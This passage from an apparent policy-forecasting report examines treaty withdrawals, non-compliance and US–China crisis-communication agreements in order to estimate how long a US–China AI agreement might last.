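Six of the seven exits happened within a year. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the cluster munitions convention. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals from the Ottawa convention on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All six withdrawals had taken effect by 20 February 2026.

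The five states were established members of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland ratified in 2012, followed by Poland (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). Only Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made them reconsider. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said the country was withdrawing because of its defence needs but would still support the convention's humanitarian goals (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

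The exit rules of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention may have encouraged states to leave early. Under its terms, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. A government that expects to need mines in a future war therefore has to leave while it is at peace.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Convention because it was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the conflict. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban landmines, calls the suspension unlawful. UN News (2025) reported indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine is still counted as a party in statistics on exits.

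Five of the convention's 166 parties, or 3 per cent, left. All five are NATO members that share a land border with Russia, and Norway is the only such member that stayed. A forecast based on the average rate for the whole convention would have badly underestimated the risk of departure for states that felt they might need the weapon. The United States and China are each other's main rival in AI, so both would be among the states more likely to leave any agreement that restricted something useful in that rivalry.

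Unlike the Ottawa convention, a US–China agreement would bind each side's main rival. Russia never joined the convention, so its neighbours were giving up a weapon that their likely enemy kept. Under a US–China agreement, either side would lose the other's restraint by leaving, which would give it a reason to stay as long as it believed the other was complying.

The landmine exits also happened close together and for the same reason. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most withdrawals from organisations are isolated, but that other states are more likely to follow when a powerful state leaves. Eight countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the five years after Britain withdrew in 2012. One could reasonably count the landmine and cluster munitions exits as a single episode, which would make two episodes of withdrawal from the weapons conventions in six decades.

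### What the United States has left

The United States has not left any of the weapons conventions in about 355 party-years, but it has left the Paris climate agreement twice in about nine years of membership, an annual rate of 22 per cent. It joined in 2016, left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States left again on 27 January 2026 and that its exit from the underlying UN climate convention is due in 2027.

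The pattern is similar at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body. The United States left under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. It has also left the World Health Organization; an earlier exit, announced during Donald Trump's first term, never took effect.

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. The number overstates the change. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful of these are on the list, including bodies for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, funds and programmes. Some bodies on the list have no member states, so the United States had no membership to give up. One of these is the UN University,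 so the publisher of their analysis had a stake in the subject. The administration stayed in the UN itself and the World Bank, where the United States has unusual voting power, and none of the ten weapons conventions was on the list.

Whether the United States leaves a treaty therefore depends heavily on the subject. Climate policy divides the two main American parties in a way that bans on biological weapons do not, and both exits from the Paris agreement followed a change of president. It is unclear whether AI will divide the parties as climate policy does, but the present dialogue with China is Trump's own project, and the first change of president it could face is in January 2029.

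The way the United States joins an agreement may also affect whether it stays. Barack Obama joined the Paris agreement without a Senate vote, whereas the Senate approved all seven of the weapons conventions the United States belongs to. The September 2026 understanding on AI is closer to Paris in this respect, because a president could drop it as easily as Trump accepted it. Senate approval offers only limited protection against withdrawal, since the United States is also leaving the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992.

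American threats to leave a treaty are less informative than actual exits. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge each other. He cancelled the exit after negotiating lower costs, particularly relative to China's. If he threatened to abandon the AI dialogue during a trade dispute, a forecaster should only modestly lower the estimated probability that it survives.

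China has not left any of the seven conventions it joined. One possible reason, from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, is that declining powers are more likely to withdraw because their bargaining position will only get worse, while rising powers can wait. Their finding covers many kinds of organisations, so it is at most weak evidence about an arms agreement. China also joined most of these conventions years after they took effect, when it could see how they worked.

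### Treaties the great powers never joined

The United States, Russia and China hold 21 of the 30 memberships they could have in the ten conventions. China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned atmospheric nuclear tests a year before China exploded its first bomb. None of the three joined the conventions banning landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia are also outside the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it no longer intended to join. This reversal doesn't appear in withdrawal statistics because the United States was never a party.

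The landmine ban was possible partly because its supporters went ahead without the great powers. Talks under an older UN convention had required consensus, and the heaviest users of mines would not agree to a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban, and 122 did so. Global Rift says the ban influenced even non-members for years. The United States did not join, and its restraint supports this claim. According to the Arms Control Association, it produced no new landmines over a long period and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, but it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

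Great powers thus tend to join the conventions they can tolerate. Washington and Moscow had little use for nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed when they gave them up. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best counterexample, because it demanded far more than a promise. It subjects chemical plants to international inspection, and it required the United States and Russia to destroy large stockpiles at great expense, although those weapons were old and of doubtful military value. Russia declared its work complete in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023.

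The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has never entered into force, so no state has been able to withdraw from it. It opened for signature in 1996 and must be ratified by 44 named states to take effect. The United States and China signed that year, but neither has ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, arguing that it should match the American position. The treaty therefore adds no withdrawals to the table, although all three powers have declined to be bound by it.

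A given great power belongs to one of these ten conventions in 70 per cent of cases, so 70 per cent is a better starting point than 97 per cent for forecasting whether the United States and China will be bound by a broad AI convention in ten years. Adding the test ban treaty lowers the figure to 21 out of 33, or 64 per cent. These figures depend on which treaties are on the list, but they suggest that joining is a bigger obstacle than staying.

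### Cheating without leaving

Withdrawal requires a public notice, and often a stated reason. A government that intends to cheat can avoid both by staying in the treaty. Schmidt acknowledges that the UN's records don't include states that stop complying without formally withdrawing.

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while violating it. It was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official records, yet when the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government was expanding a secret weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check their account. American suspicions remained unproven until a senior scientist defected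 in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Even so, the Soviet Union and Russia remained parties throughout those 17 years, so the table counts every year as a success. Counting the programme as a failure would give the three powers one failure in about 870 party-years, or 0.1 per cent a year, with an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent. This correction is small, but it includes only a violation that became known because insiders talked.

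Inspections make violations easier to prove but do not necessarily stop them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Investigators from the convention's organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the country was still a member when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

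Russia is also still a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, which Moscow denies. Staying in the convention put little burden on Russia, and leaving would have looked like an admission and taken away its vote.

A government could secretly violate a broad AI convention that had no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, and would have good reason to remain a member while doing so. Governments can train and run AI models in ordinary data centres, much as the Soviet organisation Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind civilian laboratories.

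## How have agreements between the United States and China fared?

Only the agreements that the United States and China have made with each other show how the two governments treat promises to one another. China was never a party to the agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the broad conventions involve commitments to more than a hundred other members. The agreements between the United States and China are few, the oldest dates from 1998, and several are political understandings that no court would enforce. Neither government is known to have formally left any of them. But in four crises between 1999 and 2023, the communication channels they had set up failed when the United States most wanted to use them.

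### What the two governments have promised

| Agreement | Date | Promise | Formal status | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | January 1998 | Yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air | In force | China cancelled the talks in 2022; they resumed in 2024 |
| Leaders' hotline | April 1998 | A secure line between the presidents | In force | Reportedly unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
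| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008 | A line between the defence ministries | In force | Idle in the crises of 2022 and 2023 |
| Memorandum on notifications | November 2014 | Voluntary notice of major military activities | No known withdrawal | Little public evidence of use |
| Memorandum on encounters | November 2014 | Rules of behaviour for ships and, from 2015, aircraft | No known withdrawal | Risky Chinese intercepts rose sharply in 2021–23 |
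| Commitment on commercial cyber theft | September 2015 | No state-backed theft of trade secrets for companies' benefit | Never formally renounced | Intrusions fell, then picked up again |
| Trade deal's purchase commitments | January 2020 | $200 billion of extra Chinese purchases over two years | Term ended in December 2021 | China bought about 58 per cent of the total promised |

The military agreements require very little. In the MMCA, the two defence ministries promised to consult once a year with the aim of "promoting common understandings" about what their ships and aircraft do. The 2014 memoranda are voluntary. A call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours' notice to arrange, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The link is therefore of little use in the first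 hours of an emergency.

### Four crises

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered. Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton until 14 May.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held the crew for eleven days. Karson and Koh say that calls on the hotline again went unanswered. The American ambassador eventually negotiated the crew's release.

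When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China retaliated by cancelling military talks between theatre commanders, on defence policy and under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It did not suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but Karson and Koh judge that the cancellations made the link effectively unusable. On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers the same day, but China declined. Its defence ministry said publicly that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

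The talks stayed suspended until Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke that December, and MMCA meetings resumed in April 2024. But in November 2024 China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in the talks for a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Officers still held the MMCA's annual meeting that month, and the two countries' defence ministers met again in Malaysia in October 2025.

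The evidence is much stronger for the later crises than the earlier ones. In 2022 and 2023 the Chinese government announced what it was doing, and the Pentagon's account matched. Reports of the unanswered calls in 1999 and 2001 come from the American side and don't always distinguish the hotline from ordinary calls by diplomats. But Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, described a similar problem in 2021, complaining that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room the few times Washington tried it.

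Karson and Koh treat China's failure to answer its telephone line with the United States as a way of showing displeasure. Chinese officials may also be unable to say anything until the party leadership has settled its position, which would make the first days of a crisis the worst time to call. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study from the US National Defense University, argue that China harasses American surveillance ships and aircraft because the risk of an accident might persuade Washington to stop sending them. They call this a "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase from Thomas Schelling, the strategist who had helped to suggest the Moscow hotline. The same motive may help explain the unanswered calls, since a government that uses danger as leverage has little reason to help remove it.

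### Talks that came back

The MMCA has done better than the telephone lines. Redden and Saunders write that military contacts stopped for more than a year after the 2001 collision. But *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* records that officers discussed the collision at a special MMCA meeting in Guam that September, and again at a working group in Beijing in December. The accounts can both be true if the two governments froze exchanges in general but kept the one forum for discussing such accidents. But after the Pelosi visit, China cancelled the MMCA talks along with others, and the two sides did not hold another MMCA meeting for about twenty months.

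The MMCA is now in regular use. Officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed the year's record under the 2014 encounter rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai session began two days after Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, so at least one technology dispute this year did not stop the military talks. However, both presidents currently want good relations, so 2026 is an easy test of whether the talks can survive such disputes.

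The meetings held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) may not accomplish much. Redden and Saunders found that American officers came to work out procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while their Chinese counterparts used the meetings to raise larger political and military questions. Raul Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, worked in the Pentagon on the MMCA negotiations and later advised on investigations under the agreement. His 2012 paper, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, concludes that China used the meetings mainly to object to arms sales to Taiwan and to American surveillance off its coast.

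The rules that the two governments agreed on in 2015 for encounters between their military aircraft also have a mixed record. The Pentagon counted more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The worst period came while the talks that review the rules were suspended, but intercepts began increasing before China cancelled the talks.

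### Why is there no Incidents at Sea agreement?

During the MMCA negotiations in the mid-1990s, and again after clashes in the 2000s, some American officers and scholars wanted detailed rules for ships and aircraft, closer to those in INCSEA, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. Admiral Timothy Keating supported the idea in 2007, shortly before he took command of American forces in the Pacific. Retired Rear Admiral Eric McVadon took it up after March 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship *Impeccable* south of Hainan. Two cargo ships tried to snag its towed sonar cable, then stopped in its path and forced it to make an emergency halt.

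The case for such an agreement rests largely on the Soviet precedent. McVadon reports that US–Soviet incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of INCSEA. These figures are far higher than the yearly averages implied by the totals in David Winkler's history, so the two must count different things, and only the direction of the change is much use as evidence. INCSEA also has a regular procedure for dealing with complaints, which the multilateral code for unplanned encounters at sea lacks. The code is voluntary and leaves disputes to the governments concerned. Even Pedrozo, who opposed a US–China version, accepted that an incidents agreement could help to calm an encounter.

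Pedrozo mainly objects that the two countries disagree about what ships may do. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the resources of its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from shore. China argues that it may also restrict foreign military activities there, because surveillance threatens its security and violates the convention's requirement that states use the seas for peaceful purposes. The United States, which has never ratified the convention but accepts most of it as customary law, replies that the convention forbids spying only during innocent passage through the territorial sea, the belt of water closest to the coast. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have this disagreement, because both wanted their navies to operate freely.

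That disagreement would turn a negotiation about safety into one about access. Pedrozo expected China to demand fixed minimum distances, as the Soviet Union had, and doubted that American negotiators would refuse a second time. He thought that once they accepted distances from the Chinese coast, Beijing would press for fewer surveillance missions and eventually for none.

His second objection is that INCSEA binds only navies. After 2001 China increasingly left harassment to other vessels, which rules for warships would not have covered. Ocean survey ships took over from the navy after China claimed control of all marine data collection in a 2002 law, and fisheries patrols joined them once Beijing began to complain of environmental harm. In 2009 cargo ships and trawlers carried out the most dangerous harassment. In one case two fishing vessels came within ninety feet of the American ship *Victorious*.

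Pedrozo added that an agreement would give undue status to a Chinese navy that was not the equal of the Soviet one, cast the relationship as a new cold war and duplicate international collision rules that China already ignored. Some of his objections are weaker now. The Chinese navy had no aircraft carrier in service when he was writing, but it now has three, and more warships than the US Navy. China's coast guard has been part of the armed police since 2018 and answers to the same military commission as the navy, so a new agreement could more easily include it. The argument about the law of the sea has held up better, because neither government has changed its position.

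Beijing had its own reasons to avoid detailed rules. China maintains that American surveillance is illegitimate, so accepting a code for conducting it safely would concede its legitimacy and make the flights easier to continue. Chinese officers have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters. Another Chinese officer, quoted by Redden and Saunders, told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared "about national security more".

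A consultation agreement suited both governments because neither had to give up its legal position to attend a meeting. That is why the MMCA is vague, and this has probably helped it last. But the vagueness also means the parties can meet every year without settling the question that causes most of the incidents.

Redden and Saunders attributed INCSEA to a shared fear of escalation, the growing similarity of US and Soviet surveillance, and détente. In 2012 they found all three too weak between Washington and Beijing, but thought the conditions for a better agreement might appear within ten to fifteen years. Events moved somewhat faster than they expected. In July 2014 a Chinese intelligence ship watched an American-led exercise from inside the US economic zone off Hawaii, and Washington accepted its right to be there. That November the two governments signed the encounter rules, which contain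 much of what an incidents agreement would. The governments left out their legal dispute and made the rules voluntary to avoid the problem of enforcement. The rules still apply only to military ships and aircraft.

### Cyber theft and export purchases

Two other agreements committed the governments to more than talks, and outsiders could measure the results. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline for cases that stalled. This arrangement is the closest US–China precedent for the planned AI incident channel.

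In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that breaches by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after the United States indicted five Chinese officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces, which may have curbed officers who were stealing for their own profit. FireEye could see only part of the activity, and its data could not distinguish hackers who had stopped from those who had become more careful. The pledge may have reinforced a decline that other pressures had started.

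The cyber agreement did not hold for long. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, although attacks had fallen dramatically after it was signed. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that the US government said violated the agreement. The dialogue between the two governments had already faded. Ministers met three times by December 2016, and a successor dialogue set up under Donald Trump met in October 2017 but is not publicly known to have met again. Neither side renounced the agreement, so a count of withdrawals would not show that it had broken down.

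The purchase commitments failed more visibly. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, who tracked the deal at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought about 58 per cent of the roughly $500 billion it had promised. That was less than it would have bought at 2017 levels, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. Purchases of farm goods reached 83 per cent of their target, and energy purchases reached 37 per cent.

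The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, since it stopped most travel and disrupted trade within weeks of the signing. The targets were also implausibly high from the start. Still, the United States did little when China missed them. It opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. Neither government is known to have terminated the deal.

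### The memorandum promised in September 2026

At the September summit that produced the AI understanding, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's list of outcomes. The Associated Press reported that China's foreign ministry announced the plan in a one-page statement with few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make the current stability more durable.

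Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon's statement, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither that statement nor the Chinese one, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions the memorandum. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but it was only the fourth since the group first met in October 2020.

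The Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that by mid-November the two sides were trying to finish the memorandum before the leaders met in Shenzhen, but that disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing them down. There has been no report of a signing, and Global Times's list of the year's military contacts, published on 20 November, the day after the leaders met, included the November talks but no memorandum. The text is most likely still unfinished, and this time the delay seems to come from Washington. The memorandum is therefore at the same stage as the AI incident channel, and a forecaster should not yet count it as an agreement in force.

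### Two rates

The five military and leaders' agreements are the fairest group for measuring legal survival, because the trade purchases had a fixed term and the cyber pledge limits a different kind of conduct. By early December 2026, the MMCA and the leaders' hotline had each lasted about 29 years, the Defense Telephone Link about 19, and the two memoranda about 12 each, for a total of roughly 100 agreement-years without a formal exit. The measure of practical use is the number of crises in which the two sides promptly talked through one of these channels.

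| Question | Count | Observed rate | What the count still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did either side formally leave? | 0 exits in about 100 agreement-years | 0% a year | Up to 3% a year; ten-year survival of at least 74% |
| Did a channel work promptly in a crisis? | 0 of 4 | 0% | A true success rate of up to 53% |
| The same, with October 2020 added | 1 of 5 | 20% | A true success rate of up to 66% |

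No party has left an agreement in either group, so the legal floor for US–China agreements (74 per cent) is lower than the floor for communication agreements between Washington and Moscow (92 per cent) only because the US–China record is shorter. If the five US–China agreements would all survive or all end together, the record shrinks to 29 years and the floor drops to about 36 per cent.

The crisis count needs more care, because answered calls are less likely to make news than unanswered ones. The best-known answered call came in October 2020, when American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. The count may also miss other successes. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned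 it five days later, after the governments talked, but it's unclear whether any of the agreed channels helped.

The count could also be corrected in the other direction. China had not restored the military talks when the balloon appeared, so 2022 and 2023 could count as one long failure. That would leave no successes in three cases, or one in four with the Milley call. The exact fraction matters less than which side wanted to talk. In 2020 Beijing was frightened and wanted reassurance, while in the other four cases it was angry or embarrassed and Washington wanted to talk.

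## Does the number of parties explain how long an agreement lasts?

All eight communication and conduct agreements between Washington and Moscow are still in force, while seven of their nine arms limitation agreements have ended. The number of parties cannot explain that difference, because all 17 agreements began with two parties.

The surviving agreements share other features that might explain why they lasted. The hotline, INCSEA and the missile launch notices require little, cost little and impose the same duties on both governments, which leave the routine work to technicians and officers. A broad convention such as the landmine ban differs from them in all these ways as well as in membership, so a simple comparison cannot show which difference matters, a problem statisticians call confounding.

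Depth is the most likely alternative explanation for how long an agreement lasts. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) treats a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The table sorts some agreements by depth and number of parties.

| | Two parties | Many parties |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Hotline, INCSEA, launch notices: no exits | Outer Space, Seabed and Environmental Modification treaties: no exits |
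| Deep | INF Treaty: US withdrawal; plutonium agreement: Russian withdrawal | Conventional Forces in Europe: Russian withdrawal; landmine ban: five exits; Chemical Weapons Convention: no exits |

Outcomes differ more between deep and shallow agreements than between bilateral and multilateral ones, which suggests that depth matters more than the number of parties. Classifying agreements by depth is rough, partly because it is easier to recognize an agreement as deep after a party has left it.

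How much an agreement constrains its parties can also change after they sign it. In 1972 neither superpower had a nationwide missile defence that it trusted to work, so the ABM Treaty required them to give up little. By 2001 the United States wanted to build a missile defence that the treaty prohibited. A limit on AI could become more restrictive in the same way, and probably faster, if a computing threshold that constrained nobody at signing later applied to ordinary training runs.

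### What changes when more states join

A larger body can usually survive an exit that would end a two-party deal, because the remaining members can adapt or band together. Even so, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's death. The danger is greater when several members leave and take much of the funding and leadership with them.

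Two governments can revise an agreement more easily than thirty can. In 1974 Washington and Moscow reduced the missile defence sites that the ABM Treaty allowed from two each to one, without consulting anyone else. In 1999 the members of the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, agreed to a larger revision that would have replaced the limits on NATO and the defunct Warsaw Pact with national ones. But NATO governments would not ratify the new version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect.

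A violation is also easier to answer when there are only two parties. When Russia stopped sharing data under New START, the United States withheld its own, and no other state lost anything it was owed. Downs and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell's point that in larger treaties, a member that retaliates by breaking the rules also harms members that have kept them. Each government would rather leave the punishment to another. Members may also free-ride, leaving others to bear the burden of the rules. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, governments saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries would probably ignore.

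A treaty with many parties can still be enforced. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied. The same international body oversaw both systems, so the improvement came from rules that were easier to check and enforce, not from a smaller membership.

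A broad treaty may also discourage withdrawal through the penalty that Schmidt measured among the remaining members. In a deal between Washington and Beijing, that penalty could come only from the other party, a rival that may already have little goodwill toward the country that leaves.

### Do states promise only what they would have done anyway?

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that governments generally obey treaties without much threat of punishment. In their view, most breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change. They therefore favored openness, technical help and better dispute settlement over sanctions.

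Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. Governments choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. The paper illustrates this objection with a school board member who has supported cuts to music budgets and then counts the wrong notes at concerts. She finds no more mistakes in her own district, where orchestras rehearse much less, than in a neighbouring one. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

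Their model shows why a deeper treaty needs stronger enforcement. Suppose two countries each have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them equally. Either would gain in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the threatened punishment, a period of renewed high tariffs, has to last longer.

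With a discount rate of 5 per cent per period, sustaining a 5 per cent tariff cut requires a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent return to high tariffs could sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The two countries might both prefer a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep it. The number of parties stays at two, so depth alone makes deeper cuts harder to sustain.

Arms control offers some supporting evidence. When SALT I froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, set demanding limits on the fleets of five powers and was repeatedly violated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth,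 and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit.

The main reply is that some deep agreements worked without formal enforcement. When Downs and colleagues were writing in 1996, the INF Treaty, the CFE Treaty and START I had all produced or required large arms cuts. They conceded that these cases had "no easy answer", but suspected that the collapse of the Soviet system had made the cuts much less of a sacrifice. Later events support their suspicion, since both the INF and CFE treaties broke down as Russia rebuilt its forces and its relations with NATO worsened.

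There is also reason to think that agreements shape behaviour even when they begin modestly. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a book on treaty design, points out that states tailor the details of agreements to the problems they face, including rules on duration, monitoring and withdrawal. They would have little reason to do this if the promises never constrained anyone. This evidence is indirect, since governments also bargain over wording for domestic reasons.

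Given the selection argument, a forecaster can infer less from an agreement's survival, but surviving agreements may still have achieved something. INCSEA looks shallow by most measures, yet participants described specific practices that each navy stopped after the other complained.

### What statistical studies have measured

The most detailed statistical work on how two-party agreements end concerns military alliances. In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A member violated or abandoned 105 of them, and the parties renegotiated the main obligations of another 75. A further 47 ended on schedule or after serving their purpose, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 had not ended in any of these ways when the data ended.

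The alliances that ended had lasted an average of 9.3 years, or about 2,400 alliance-years in total. The annual rate of violation was therefore at most 4.4 per cent, since including the remaining alliances' years would lower it somewhat. This is higher than the 2.3 per cent a year for withdrawals and suspensions among the superpowers' arms-limiting agreements, so having only two parties evidently does not make an agreement last.

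Leeds and Savun used a competing-risks model, which treats violation, renegotiation and other endings as separate risks. The model estimates how each circumstance changes the hazard, which is the chance that an alliance still in force at a given moment will then end in a particular way. A change of more than 10 per cent in either member's share of world power since signing raised the hazard of an early end by 88 per cent. A change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 per cent. A new alliance with an outside state more than tripled it, although the researchers caution that some governments seek a new partner because they already want to leave the old one.

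Alliance design mattered as well. Alliances that also promised non-military cooperation had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation. Alliances with fixed terms were much more likely to be renegotiated. But formally ratified treaties were no less likely to end in violation than executive agreements or diplomatic notes. If the same holds between rivals, the uncertain legal status of the September 2026 AI understanding is less of a weakness than it seems.

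Findings about alliances apply only partly to agreements between rivals. Allies usually cooperate against a common enemy, so they have less reason to continue if that enemy weakens. The United States and China are each other's main concern, and better relations could make an AI agreement easier to keep but also make it seem less necessary. Cooperation on other issues may also work differently, because it gives allies more to lose, but linking AI talks to trade also exposes the talks to trade disputes. The finding most likely to apply to a US–China deal is that agreements become vulnerable when the conditions behind them change.

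Leeds and Savun left out multilateral alliances because members can leave on different dates, so their results cannot show whether two-party alliances last longer than larger ones. They also excluded pure non-aggression pacts, which require no active coordination.

Research on non-aggression pacts is closer to the case of rivals but does not fill this gap. Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast examined 123 bilateral pacts and 14 multilateral ones. They found that states are more likely to sign one if they have recently ended a rivalry, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* The selection problem applies here too, because peace after such a pact may result more from the end of the rivalry than from the pact. Researchers also disagree about whether these pacts reduce conflict.

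Part of that disagreement is over which agreements to count. Only 29 of the 137 agreements in Lupu and Poast's data are labeled non-aggression pacts, and governments negotiated 22 of those between 1919 and 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve and Nazi Germany six. The most famous, between those two governments, lasted less than two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. It was a two-party agreement between rival great powers, though few people would use it to forecast an AI deal.

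Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 bilateral and multilateral agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. The typical agreement has a finite duration, as do more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. About 70 per cent of the agreements have withdrawal clauses, while only 19 per cent have escape clauses, which let a party set aside some duties without leaving. Koremenos argues that the number of parties helps determine such features, since large groups often find central bodies more efficient than many separate exchanges. The study covers how states design agreements and doesn't measure how long they last, but it does suggest that the number of parties may affect survival indirectly, through the institutions that states build.

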